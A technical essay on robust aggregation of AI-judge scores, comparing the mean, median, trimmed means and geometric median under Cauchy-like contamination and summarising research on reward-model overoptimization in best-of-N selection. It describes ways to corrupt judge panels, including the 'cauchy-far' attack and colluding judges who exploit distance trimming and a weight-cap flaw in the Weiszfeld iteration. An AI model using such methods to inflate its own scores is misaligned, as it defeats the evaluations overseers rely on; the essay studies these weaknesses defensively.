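The proof doesn't assume that the judges are independent. Even judges who saw the Cauchy score and tried to offset it could not restore the mean's expected value, unless at least one of them gave scores that also lacked an expected value. The same inequality holds for the positive and negative parts of M separately, so both parts have infinite expected values, and the expected value of M is undefined rather than infinite. The expected squared error is infinite.

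A judge who only occasionally gives a Cauchy score has the same effect. If the contamination rate is α, then E|score| is at least α × E|X|, which is infinite even if α is one in a billion. When several judges may be contaminated, there is a positive probability under Huber's model that a given judge gives the only Cauchy score on the panel. E|M| is infinite conditional on that event, and therefore infinite overall. This step uses independence, because the errors of two judges would cancel exactly if they were always T and −T.

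### The "cauchy-far" attack

The proof does not say how large an error anyone would see. For that, we need a particular Cauchy distribution. Acharya and colleagues simulated an attack they call "cauchy-far", which replaces a judge's score with

y* + 10 + 2(s_max − s_min)T,

where y* is the true score, s_max and s_min are the ends of the score range, and T is a standard Cauchy value, drawn separately for each attribute. On HelpSteer 2, the judges' scores ran from −1 to 4, because a few fell outside the rubric's 0-to-4 scale. With that range of 5, the bad score is y* + 10 + 10T. (The rubric's own range would make the scale 8 instead of 10, which changes the figures below only slightly.)

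For a true score of 2.5, the bad score has a median of 12.5 and quartiles of 2.5 and 22.5. Only about 6% of such scores land between 0 and 4.

Replacing one judge's exactly true score with a cauchy-far score shifts the mean of N judges by (10/N)(1 + T), or (10/3)(1 + T) for three judges. The last four columns of the table give the chance that the mean shifts by more than the stated size in either direction.

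| Judges | Median shift | Quartiles | Beyond 1 | Beyond 10 | Beyond 100 | Beyond 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 0 and 6.7 | 90% | 23% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0 and 0.67 | 23% | 2.1% | 0.21% | 0.021% |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0 and 0.067 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 0.021% | 0.0021% |

With three judges, the mean is nearly always off by more than 1, which is a serious error on a five-level scale. If each of 1,000 items has one such score, about two will have a mean off by more than 1000. Multiplying the number of judges by ten divides the shift by ten, so each probability moves one column to the left.

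### One faulty judge or a fixed share of them

In the table, panels of every size have exactly one bad score. The median absolute shift in the mean is then 10√2/N, or about 14.1/N. This shrinks faster than ordinary noise, as does the effect of a bad score of fixed size. If the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical shift drops below the typical noise at about 1,800 judges. The mean of a large enough panel is therefore very likely to be close to the true score, even though the mean has no expected value at any panel size.

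Matters are different if a fixed share of the judges fails. The sum of K independent standard Cauchy values has the same distribution as K times one of them, so K bad scores shift the mean by

(K/N) × 10(1 + T).

As the panel grows, K/N approaches the contamination rate α, and the distribution of the shift approaches that of 10α(1 + T), whose spread doesn't depend on the number of judges. At a contamination rate of 10%, the limiting shift has a median of 1, quartiles of 0 and 2, and a 6.4% chance of being beyond 10 in either direction.

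When bad scores have an expected value, the error in the panel's mean approaches a fixed number as the panel grows, such as the 3 points per attribute in the simulation with bad scores 10 points too high. With Cauchy bad scores, the error approaches a fixed distribution, so it still varies from one large panel to another. Two panels of a million judges each could score the same item several points apart, and neither would be more reliable than the other.

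The shift also has the distribution of (K/N) × 10(1 + T) whether the K faulty judges fail independently or share one broken parser that gives them all the same T. Unlike most independent errors, independent Cauchy errors don't partly cancel when averaged.

The same calculation applies to a benchmark total. Suppose three judges score 1,000 items and 10% of their 3,000 scores are bad. The average over all the items is off by about 1 + T, the same error as for one item scored by a very large panel. Adding items doesn't make the total more reliable, so a developer comparing two models by their totals could easily rank them in the wrong order.

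### Unlimited influence, no expected value, large error

Three claims about the mean are easy to confuse. The first, that a single score can move the mean without limit, follows from averaging and is true whatever distribution the scores come from. The second, that the mean has no expected value, depends on the tails of that distribution. The third, that the mean is usually far from the truth, depends on where the bad scores are centred, how spread out they are and how many judges there are.

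One of the last two claims can be true while the other is false. In the following cases, one of three judges gives a bad score and the other two give the true score.

| Bad score | Does the mean have an expected value? | Median size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1,000,000 above the truth | Yes | 333,333 |
| Cauchy, centred on the truth, scale 0.000001 | No | 0.0000003 |
| Cauchy, centred on the truth, scale 1 | No | 0.33 |
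| Cauchy-far, scale 10 | No | 4.7 |

If one judge always scores a million too high, the panel's mean has a finite bias and a finite variance, but it is useless. Only about six in a million cauchy-far scores would distort the mean more.

The Cauchy judge with a scale of 0.000001 is nearly perfect. This judge shifts the mean by more than 1 only about once in 4.7 million items, so few users would notice a fault. But the expected squared error is infinite, which makes this judge worse by that measure than the judge who is always a million too high. Expected squared error is therefore a poor way to compare judges of this kind, and an infinite value is not in itself a reason to reject one.

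If the Cauchy judge has a scale of 1 and the right centre, the panel's mean is as likely to be too high as too low, but it is off by more than 1 on about 20% of items.

Cauchy-far combines two faults, an offset of 10 and a Cauchy term. The offset alone would bias the mean of three judges by 3.3. The Cauchy term alone would leave the median correct and produce shifts with a median size of 3.3. The offset causes much of the typical damage, and the enormous errors come from the Cauchy term. An experiment that only tests the two faults together can't show how much of the damage is due to the Cauchy distribution's lack of an expected value.

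### What replaces the bias formula

Acharya and colleagues call cauchy-far "the empirical analogue of the adversarial choice" in their proposition on the mean's bias, but the analogy is loose. The proposition covers only bad scores that have an expected value, and its adversary must pick a more extreme score as the panel grows. A single judge whose scores follow a fixed Cauchy distribution leaves the mean without an expected value at every panel size, so neither result implies the other.

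The bias formula does have a counterpart for Cauchy scores, if we ask for the chance of a large error instead of the average error. If judge i gives a Cauchy score of scale γ with probability αᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the mean shifts by more than a large amount t is approximately

(1/N) Σ αᵢ × 2γ/(πt).

The approximate chance that the panel's mean shifts by more than t has the same form as the bias formula, with 2γ/(πt) in place of μᵢ − y*. Suppose one judge of three has a contamination rate of 10%, with scale γ = 10. The chance of a shift beyond 100 is then about 0.2%, or about 0.6% if all three judges have that rate. Adding sound judges lowers this chance, but adding judges with the same contamination rate does not.

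### Picking the item with the highest mean

With a 0.6% chance of an absurd score, anyone reading the scores one by one would mostly see sensible numbers. These rare errors are much more likely to matter when developers use judges to choose the best of many candidates, as they often do, because they pick the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a panel of three scores 100 items, each score has a 10% chance of being cauchy-far, and clean scores stay between 0 and 4. An item has at least one bad score with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A clean item can't have a mean above 4. A contaminated item exceeds 4 with a probability of at least 44%, even if its true score is 0 and the sound judges give it 0. The chance that no contaminated item exceeds 4 is therefore at most

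(1 − 0.271 × 0.437)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000003.

The winner is almost certain to be a contaminated item, and half the time its mean is more than about 50 points too high. If the contamination rate is only 1%, the chance that a contaminated item wins is still at least 73%. With 1,000 items at that rate, a contaminated winner is again almost certain.

If bad scores were always 10 points too high, contaminated items would also rise to the top. But every item with one bad score would get the same bonus, so the better ones among them would still tend to rank first. With Cauchy scores, the bonuses vary far more than the items' quality does, so quality hardly affects which item ranks first.

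Suppose an item's score is its true value plus a standard Cauchy error, and the score is 100. If the true value is 4, the error was 96, and if it is 0, the error was 100. The Cauchy density is only 1.09 times as high at 96 as at 100, so the score is almost no evidence that the true value is 4 rather than 0. If the error were standard normal, the ratio would be about 10¹⁷⁰, and the same score would be overwhelming evidence for 4.

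Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for reward models, which are trained to score text and so act as judges. They model the score as the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy enough tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of items that score above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. The theorem doesn't need the error to have an expected value, so it covers Cauchy errors.

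Kwa and colleagues' better-known result concerns training a model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Developers usually measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no drift. This result doesn't cover Cauchy rewards, because the proof requires the original model's expected reward to be finite.

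Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-N selection, where a program generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. They assume that true quality is bounded and that errors are independent of it. As the number of candidates grows, the expected quality of the chosen answer depends on the tail of the errors:

- With normal errors, it rises towards the best possible quality.
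- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the average.
- With Student-t or Pareto errors, or any mixture that contains them, it returns to the average.

The Cauchy distribution is the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. The winner's expected true score also returns to the average fastest when the tails are heaviest. Under the rate that Gui and colleagues derive, the winner among the 100 items above is on average only about 0.06 better than a random item if true scores have a standard deviation of 1.

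The effect on selection therefore depends on how the error's tail compares with an exponential, not on whether the errors have an expected value. Lognormal errors have finite moments of every order, but they still send the chosen answer's quality back to the average. Kwa and colleagues accordingly call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, a much weaker condition than lacking an expected value.

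A guarantee about scores may also not guarantee quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the expected score of the best of n answers can rise. It assumes that the chance of a score beyond t is at most 2exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some K and θ, which makes every moment finite. The bound grows as (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 answers roughly quadruples the bound, whereas the largest of that many Cauchy scores typically becomes about 100 times as large. The bound limits how inflated the winning score can be, but if the errors have tails of this shape with θ below 1, the winner's true quality still falls back to the average as n grows, by the theorem of Gui and colleagues.

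Selection can fail without heavy tails if the errors depend on quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct and incorrect answers whose scores are both normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, incorrect answers eventually win. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

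n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

answers, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about seven answers. Under these conditions, selection does worse than a random choice as n grows. Independent Cauchy errors make selection useless rather than harmful, a distinction that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as weak and strong Goodhart.

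A small test may not reveal this kind of problem. Gui and colleagues show that if a fault affects only the top fraction δ of scores, it rarely appears when selecting among far fewer than 1/δ candidates. A panel that gives one candidate in 10,000 an absurd mean would probably pass a trial with 100 candidates and fail in a search over 100,000.

There is little evidence that actual reward models have Cauchy-like errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, using up to 30,000 texts per test, and found that scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. The spread of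 the highest scores did not predict where selection failed. Finding the failures required knowing which answers were correct.

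## Why the median survives, and when it fails

Unlike the mean, the median depends on whether an extreme score is high or low, but not on how extreme it is. Suppose two sound judges give 2.4 and 2.8 and a third gives any number x. The median is x if x lies between 2.4 and 2.8, 2.4 if x is lower, and 2.8 if x is higher, so a score of 3 million has the same effect as a score of 3.

If fewer than half of the N scores are contaminated, the median lies between the smallest and the largest clean score. At most half of the scores can be strictly below the median. If the median were above every clean score, more than half of the scores would be strictly below it, because the clean scores are a majority. The same argument rules out a median below every clean score. The proof makes no assumption about how the contaminated scores arise, so it also covers an attacker who sees all the clean scores before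 choosing the contaminated ones.

With few contaminated scores, the bound is tighter. Suppose K of N = 2k + 1 scores are contaminated, with K at most k, and the clean scores in ascending order are c₁, c₂ and so on. Then

c₍ₖ₊₁₋K₎ ≤ median ≤ c₍ₖ₊₁₎.

In a panel of eleven with one contaminated score, the median lies between the fifth and sixth of the ten clean scores. With five contaminated scores, it can be anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the six clean scores. It reaches one of those extremes when the contaminated scores are all above or all below the clean ones.

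Since the median stays among the clean scores, its error is never larger than the largest clean error. For any p > 0 and true score y*,

E|median − y*|ᵖ ≤ Σ E|cᵢ − y*|ᵖ,

where the sum runs over the clean scores. If the clean scores have a finite variance, the median's expected squared error is finite too, even if the contaminated scores are Cauchy-distributed.

The median's error can be finite and still large. If one of three judges always scores far above the other two, the median is the higher of the two clean scores. For normal clean scores with standard deviation σ, it is too high by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, on average. The median limits the third judge's effect, but its expected squared error is σ², the same as a single sound judge's, so the panel no longer improves accuracy by that measure.

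The "cauchy-far" attack, whose scores are centred 10 points above the truth with a scale of 10, is slightly less one-sided. If the true score is 2.5 and the clean scores are 2.4 and 2.8, the median is 2.8 about 75% of the time and 2.4 about 25%, so it averages 2.7.

### Why no similar rule tolerates more

The bound gives the median's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad scores that can move it without limit. Fewer than N/2 bad scores can't do this, but ⌈N/2⌉ (half of N, rounded up) can. If that many scores all equal some huge number u, the median is u when N is odd and halfway between u and a clean score when N is even. The breakdown point is therefore ⌈N/2⌉/N, which is 2/3 for three judges, 1/2 for four and 6/11 for eleven. Panels of three and four judges both tolerate only one bad score.

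Other positions in the sorted list tolerate fewer bad scores than the median. A theorem in *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* shows that the jth lowest of N scores tolerates j − 1 or N − j bad ones, whichever is smaller. In a panel of eleven, the sixth score tolerates five bad scores, the third tolerates two and the lowest tolerates none. Reporting the lowest score to be cautious is therefore as vulnerable to one bad judge as reporting the mean.

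The median is also the best possible in a much larger class of rules, those that are translation-equivariant. This means that adding the same number to every score adds that number to the result. The mean and the median both have this property. To see why no such rule can have a higher breakdown point, take four scores and add a large number λ to the last two:

(x₁, x₂, x₃ + λ, x₄ + λ).

This panel differs in two scores from the original panel, and in two scores from the original panel with λ added to every score. Suppose that changing two scores could never move the rule's result by more than M. The mixed panel's result would then be within M of both the original result, r, and r + λ, which is impossible once λ exceeds 2M. For an odd panel, the same argument works with a bare majority of the judges shifted.

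Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces the bound to David Donoho's 1982 work. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, studied how such limits depend on the kind of equivariance for data with several components, such as judges' scores on several attributes.

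Davies and Gather think the link between equivariance and breakdown is fragile. Their example is the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, followed by the same three numbers with λ added. Every translation-equivariant rule breaks down on this sample because nothing distinguishes the two halves. If the fourth number is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, some equivariant rule could use that difference to keep its estimate near the first half, but the median still breaks down. Rousseeuw was not persuaded, because breakdown is a worst-case concept and one fatal sample is enough to prove the bound. That seems right for an attacker, who can choose the sample, but a software fault would rarely produce an exact shifted copy of the clean scores.

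Rules outside this class can exceed the limit. If evaluators know that true scores lie between 0 and 4, they can clip the result to that range. This raises the breakdown point to 1 even for the mean, although the result can still be wrong by as much as 4 points.

### The bias that remains

A minority of bad scores can't carry the median away, but it can push it to one side. Suppose the panel is very large, each score has contamination rate α, and the clean scores are normally distributed around the true score with standard deviation σ. The worst case is that all the contaminated scores are too high. The median is then the point b above the true score at which the clean scores alone make up half of the panel:

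(1 − α)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, so b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α))).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The table compares this worst case with the cauchy-far attack for σ = 0.5, again with a very large panel.

| Contamination rate | Worst-case bias of the median | Bias under cauchy-far |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.07σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.27σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 0.42σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 0.63σ |

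Cauchy-far is a fairly mild attack on the median because about a quarter of its scores fall below the true score and offset some of those above it. A Cauchy distribution centred on the true score would not bias the median. A judge who gives every answer the top score comes close to the worst case if true scores are well below the top.

An attacker also gains little by using extreme scores. In *Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median*, Ruckdeschel (2010) studied contamination that becomes rarer as the sample grows, and found that bad values do nearly all the harm they can to the median once they are a modest distance from the centre. For normal data and a sample of 100, his formula gives a distance of about 0.85σ. Scores that close to the centre would pass any range check and most human inspection.

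No other rule can remove this bias. With σ = 1, suppose the scores have density (1 − α)φ(x) up to b and (1 − α)φ(x − 2b) beyond it, where φ is the standard normal density. This distribution is symmetric about b. It could come from judges whose true score is 0 and whose contaminated scores are too high, or from judges whose true score is 2b and whose contaminated scores are too low. Both cases produce the same distribution, so even with unlimited scores, any rule is off by at least b in one of them.

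Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) uses a related construction to prove that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any translation-equivariant rule. Acharya and colleagues base a lower bound on the same ambiguity. The largest gap they find between two indistinguishable true scores is exactly 2b.

All of this assumes that the clean scores are symmetric about the truth, not merely unbiased. Suppose every judge gives a 3 with probability 3/4 and a 1 with probability 1/4. If the true score is 2.5, each judge is unbiased, and so is the mean. But the median of a large panel is 3, a bias of 0.5 without any contamination. With three judges, the median is 2.69 on average.

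### When most of the panel fails by chance

So far, a minority of the panel was contaminated, or the panel was so large that chance hardly mattered. On a small panel, judges who fail independently will sometimes form a majority. With three judges, the probability that at least two scores are contaminated is

3α²(1 − α) + α³ = 3α² − 2α³.

| Contamination rate | 3 judges | 5 judges | 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
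| 3.4% | 0.34% | 0.037% | 0.00006% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.030% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

At a contamination rate of 10%, the median of three judges loses its protection on about one item in 36. At 30%, it does so on more than one in five, and going from three judges to five helps only a little. An even-sized panel is more vulnerable because half of its judges are enough to break the median. With four judges and a rate of 10%, at least two are contaminated 5.2% of the time, nearly twice as often as with three.

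If the contamination rate α is below 1/2, the risk of a contaminated majority eventually falls exponentially with the number of judges, N. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this risk by exp(−2N(1/2 − α)²), which is 0.03% for 100 judges at α = 30%. At α = 1/2, the risk is 50% for any panel with an odd number of judges. Above 1/2, larger panels are more likely to fail.

These events matter even when they are rare, because the error they cause has no upper limit. Suppose every contaminated score lies a very large distance D above the truth. The mean of three judges then has a bias of αD, and the median has a bias of about (3α² − 2α³)D. At α = 10%, the median's bias is 0.028D and the mean's is 0.1D. At 40%, they are 0.352D and 0.4D. Both biases grow without limit as D does, so the median of a finite panel also has the unbounded bias for which Acharya and colleagues criticise the mean. The median's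 advantage is a much smaller chance of a large error, provided that the contamination rate is well below 1/2.

Ruckdeschel proves the corresponding result for expected squared error, that a bad value placed far enough out pushes the median's error past any limit, however large the sample. He came to the problem through a 2003 simulation study, in which the standard large-sample approximation became much more accurate, even for samples of 5 and 10, once he excluded samples in which most values were contaminated. His formal results exclude them too. This is reasonable in theory, because such samples become exponentially rare as the sample size grows, but an evaluator who doesn't know which scores are bad can't tell which samples to exclude.

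Even when most scores are contaminated, the median doesn't always move far. If two of three scores have large Cauchy errors, they fall on opposite sides of the truth with a probability of about 3/8, and the median is then the clean score.

### Which moments the median has

When the number of Cauchy judges is fixed and below half, the median has every moment that the clean scores have. Random contamination changes this. Suppose each of three judges independently gives a Cauchy score of scale γ with probability α. For large x, a score exceeds x with probability of about q = αγ/(πx). The median exceeds x only if at least two scores do, which has probability

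3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 3q² = 3α²γ²/(π²x²).

The median of three scores is far off only when two of them are extreme in the same direction, so the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x² for the median, compared with 1/x for the mean. When 10% of scores are cauchy-far, the mean is off by more than 100 on about 0.6% of items and the median on about 0.006%. Among 1,000 items, the largest error is typically about 900 for the mean and about 33 for the median.

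The expected absolute value of the median of three is the integral of P(|median| > x) over all positive x, which is finite because this probability falls like 1/x² for large x. The expected square is the integral of 2x × P(|median| > x), which is infinite because the integrand falls only like 1/x. The median of three therefore has an expected value but an infinite variance. Its RMSE in any experiment will still be finite, but tends to rise slowly as the number of items grows.

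For N = 2k + 1 judges, the median exceeds x only if at least k + 1 scores do, so its tail falls as 1/xᵏ⁺¹ and its p-th moment exists when p is below k + 1. The variance first becomes finite with five judges, since with four the tail still falls as 1/x². Averkamp and Houdré (2005), in *Wavelet thresholding for nonnecessarily Gaussian noise*, prove a bound of this kind for independent values that need not share a distribution, which suits a panel of dissimilar judges. To remove heavy-tailed noise from signals, they replaced each data point with the median of its neighbours so that methods requiring several finite moments would work. Their example is the median of 13 Cauchy values, which has every moment below the seventh.

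The median gains moments even when every score is Cauchy-distributed and none is clean. Cook, in *Cauchy distribution parameter estimation*, gives the density of the median of n = 2k + 1 standard Cauchy values:

f(x) = n!/(k!)² × (1/4 − arctan²(x)/π²)ᵏ × 1/(π(1 + x²)).

For large x, the bracket is close to 1/(π|x|), so each additional pair of judges makes the density fall faster by one power of x. With five judges, the median's variance is about 1.22.

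Sorted scores other than the median can also have expected values. *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables* (2018) restates a condition P. K. Sen published in 1959. If E|X|^δ is finite for some δ between 0 and 1, then the ith lowest of n independent values has an expected value whenever i lies between 1/δ and n + 1 − 1/δ. Cauchy values meet the condition for every δ below 1, so every sorted score except the lowest and the highest has an expected value. The mean fails because it includes those two.

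A finite expected value is enough for the law of large numbers. *A new class of tests for convex-ordered families* (2025) proves a version for estimates of expected order statistics, and gives the median of three Cauchy values as an example in which the estimate converges. In a benchmark, the average of the panel medians therefore converges as the number of independent items grows, unlike the average of the panel means. With three judges, the median has infinite variance, but this slows convergence only slightly, with the error shrinking as √(log n/n) over n items instead of 1/√n. The average converges to the median's expected value, which includes any bias.

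### The price on clean scores

On clean, normally distributed scores, the median is less precise than the mean. With three judges, the median's variance is (1 − √3/π)σ², or 0.449σ², and the mean's is σ²/3. The median's efficiency, which is the mean's variance divided by the median's, is therefore 0.74. The typical error is 0.67σ for the median and 0.58σ for the mean.

For larger odd panels, the efficiency falls to 0.70 with five judges and approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as the panel grows. This limit follows from a formula Loh derives for the median's variance in large samples, 1/(4Nf²), where f is the density of the scores at their median. For normal scores, f = 1/(σ√(2π)), which gives a variance of πσ²/(2N). The median of about 157 judges' scores is therefore as precise as the mean of 100. With four judges, the efficiency is higher, at 0.84, because the median is then the average of the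 middle two scores.

If all the scores are Cauchy-distributed with scale γ, the density at the median is 1/(πγ), and the sample median of N scores has a large-sample variance of π²γ²/(4N). The best possible estimator has a variance of 2γ²/N, so the median's efficiency is 8/π², or 0.81. Its efficiency is much lower on small panels. With five judges, the median's variance is 1.22γ² and the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators is 0.4γ², so its efficiency is about 0.33.

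Whether the median is worth its larger error on clean scores depends on the faults a panel actually has. Suppose the true score is 2.5, clean scores are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each judge's parser independently returns 0 on 3.4% of items. With three judges, the RMSE is 0.40 for the mean and 0.38 for the median. With five, it is 0.31 and 0.29. The median's advantage is so small in both cases that a somewhat lower failure rate would reverse the order.

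## Trimmed means, geometric medians and medians of means

The median is imprecise on clean panels because it uses only the middle one or two scores. Several other rules use more of the panel and still resist extreme scores. They differ in how many bad scores they tolerate, and some have settings that an evaluator must choose in advance.

### Trimming by rank

A trimmed mean sorts the N scores, drops the m lowest and the m highest, and averages the rest. It equals the mean when m = 0 and the median when m is as large as possible. If five judges give 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.8 and 900, the trimmed mean with m = 1 is (2.3 + 2.4 + 2.8) / 3 = 2.5.

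If at most m scores are bad, every score left after trimming lies within the range of the clean scores. The rule drops the m highest scores, so if a remaining score were higher than every clean score, it and the m dropped scores would all be bad, for a total of m + 1. The same argument works at the low end. But if m + 1 judges give the same huge score, one of those scores remains, so the breakdown point is (m + 1)/N. The trimmed mean fails when the bad scores on one side outnumber the scores it drops there, although it can remove up to 2m bad scores if they are split evenly between the two ends.

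For five clean judges with normal errors, the trimmed mean with m = 1 has an efficiency of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the median. If one of the five judges instead gives a huge score, the trimmed mean drops that score and the lowest clean one. The mean of the remaining three is too high by 0.34σ on average, compared with 0.30σ for the median.

If m, the number of scores trimmed from each end, is at least 1, the trimmed mean still has an expected value when one judge's scores are Cauchy. If every judge may give a Cauchy score at random, a very large error requires m + 1 extreme scores on the same side, so the probability of an error beyond x falls as 1/x^(m+1). With m = 1, the trimmed mean has an expected value but infinite variance, however large the panel is.

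The evaluator has to choose m, and the contamination rate alone doesn't settle the choice, because the number of bad scores varies from item to item. With eleven judges and a rate of 10%, an item has 1.1 bad scores on average, but 30% of items have at least two, 9% have at least three and 1.9% have at least four. To guarantee protection on 98% of items, the evaluator needs m = 3, which leaves five scores to average.

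With enough data, trimming has a strong guarantee. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, analyse a version that uses half of the data to set a lower and an upper cut-off, moves any score in the other half that falls outside them to the nearer cut-off, and averages that half. For any distribution with a finite variance, the error is at most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ, where n is the size of each half. At 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 56 scores, far more than most judge panels provide.

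### Trimming by distance

In the longer version of their paper, Acharya and colleagues define the trimmed mean differently. They discard the fraction β of scores farthest from the sample mean and average the rest. Bad scores also affect the sample mean, so one can hide another, which statisticians call masking.

Suppose the scores are 2, 2.5, 3, 1000 and 100,000, and the last two are bad. The mean is about 20,200. The score farthest from it is 100,000, but the second farthest is the clean 2, because 1000 is closer to the mean than any clean score. If the rule discards two scores, it keeps 2.5, 3 and 1000, and returns about 335. Acharya and colleagues warn that bad scores survive if β is smaller than the contamination rate, but here one survives even though both are 40%.

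Trimming by rank with m = 1 also returns 335, because two bad scores are on the same side. If the evaluator discards four scores, trimming two from each end by rank returns 3, whereas discarding the four farthest from the mean returns 1000.

Two colluding judges can defeat distance trimming, however many scores it discards, with the same trick that defeated the selection rule Blanchard and colleagues discussed. One gives an enormous score and the other gives the resulting mean, which is at distance zero and so is discarded last. On a panel of three or more, a single extreme score is always the farthest from the mean and is discarded first, so the breakdown point is 2/N.

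In the workshop version of the paper, Acharya and colleagues instead measure distance from "the current estimate". If this means recomputing the mean after each removal, it solves the problem in the example. After 100,000 is removed, the mean of the rest is about 252, so 1,000 is removed next, and the remaining three scores average 2.5. This version tolerates as many bad scores as it discards, as long as the clean scores are a majority. A minority of very distant scores can't pull the mean more than halfway towards the most distant one, so a bad score is always farthest from the mean.

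With three judges and one discard, both versions average the two closest scores. If one judge is far off, this gives an expected squared error of 0.5σ², compared with σ² for the median. If all three judges are sound, the rule throws away a good score, so its error is 0.64σ², compared with 0.45σ² for the median. The rule beats the median only if more than about 27% of items have a bad score.

### The geometric median

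Judges often score several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness and verbosity, so each judge gives a vector of scores. The simplest extension of the median is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each attribute separately. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the judges' vectors y₁, …, y_N:

z = arg min Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. With one attribute, it is the plain median.

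Suppose each judge pulls z towards their own vector with a force of 1, whatever the distance. The geometric median is the point where these forces balance, or a judge's own vector if the other judges' combined pull there is at most 1. If z were very far from all the clean vectors, they would all pull it in nearly the same direction, and a minority of bad judges could not hold it there. The breakdown point is therefore ⌈N/2⌉/N, the same as the median's.

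A Cauchy score pulls on the geometric median with a force of 1, however far away it is. If two clean vectors are a distance D apart, the geometric median of three judges stays within 0.29D of the line segment between them, wherever the third vector is. If judges fail at random, two of the three may give extreme scores, so the geometric median still has infinite variance, as the median does.

### Computing it

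No formula gives the geometric median in general, so programs usually approximate it with the Weiszfeld iteration. This starts from the mean and repeatedly computes a weighted average in which each judge's weight is 1/dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance from the current estimate:

z_new = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ).

Acharya and colleagues use an example in which the true scores on two attributes are (2.5, 2.5), on a scale from 0 to 5, and one judge gives (0, 5). If three clean judges give (2.3, 2.6), (2.4, 2.3) and (2.8, 2.5), the mean of all four is about (1.88, 3.10). The first step from the mean toward the geometric median reduces the bad judge's share of the weight from 25% to 10% and moves the estimate to (2.22, 2.73). Further steps bring it to (2.3, 2.6), the first judge's vector.

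The formula divides by zero if an estimate lands exactly on a judge's vector. Vardi and Zhang, in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, fixed this by computing the combined pull r of the other judges. If r is at most 1, the point is the geometric median. If r is larger, the next estimate gives weight 1/r to the current point and 1 − 1/r to the weighted average of the other judges' vectors. They proved that this method converges from any starting point.

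Acharya and colleagues cite this correction, but their algorithm instead caps each judge's weight at 1/η for some small η. With five or more judges, this can fail if the mean coincides with a judge's vector. The first step is then extremely short, and the program stops immediately if η is too small compared with the stopping tolerance. The two colluding judges who defeated distance trimming could exploit this to make the program return the second colluder's vector. On panels of three or four, a judge's vector that equals the mean is a geometric median, so stopping there is correct.

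### Minsker's lemma

A lemma by Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, limits how far the geometric median can be from the truth. Suppose that at most a fraction α of the judges' vectors, with α below 1/2, are more than a distance r from some point, such as the true scores. The geometric median is then within C_α r of that point, where

C_α = (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

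Here α is the actual fraction of distant vectors on one item, rather than the probability that a score is contaminated.

The proof uses the balance of forces. Let Δ be the distance from the geometric median to the true scores, and suppose it is larger than r. Each vector within r of the truth pulls towards the truth with a force of at least √(1 − r²/Δ²), and each of the others pulls away with a force of at most 1. The forces can balance only if

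(1 − α)√(1 − r²/Δ²) ≤ α,

and solving for Δ gives Δ ≤ C_α r.

The constant is 1.15 for one bad judge in three, 1.34 for two in five and 1.81 for five in eleven. It grows without limit as α approaches 1/2. It is always 1 for the plain median of a single attribute. Adding judges at the same α doesn't improve the bound, because r depends on how far individual clean judges are from the truth.

### Is it better than the coordinate-wise median?

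In the (0, 5) example with the clean scores above, the coordinate-wise median is (2.35, 2.55), an error of 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the geometric median. Acharya and colleagues nevertheless use the example to argue for the geometric median. They say that the coordinate-wise median doesn't discount the bad judge, because 0 and 5 are both on the scale, while the geometric median gives less weight to a vector that is 3.54 away from the truth. But the coordinate-wise median counts the bad judge as only one low score on the first attribute and one high score on the second, and it stays within the clean judges' range on both.

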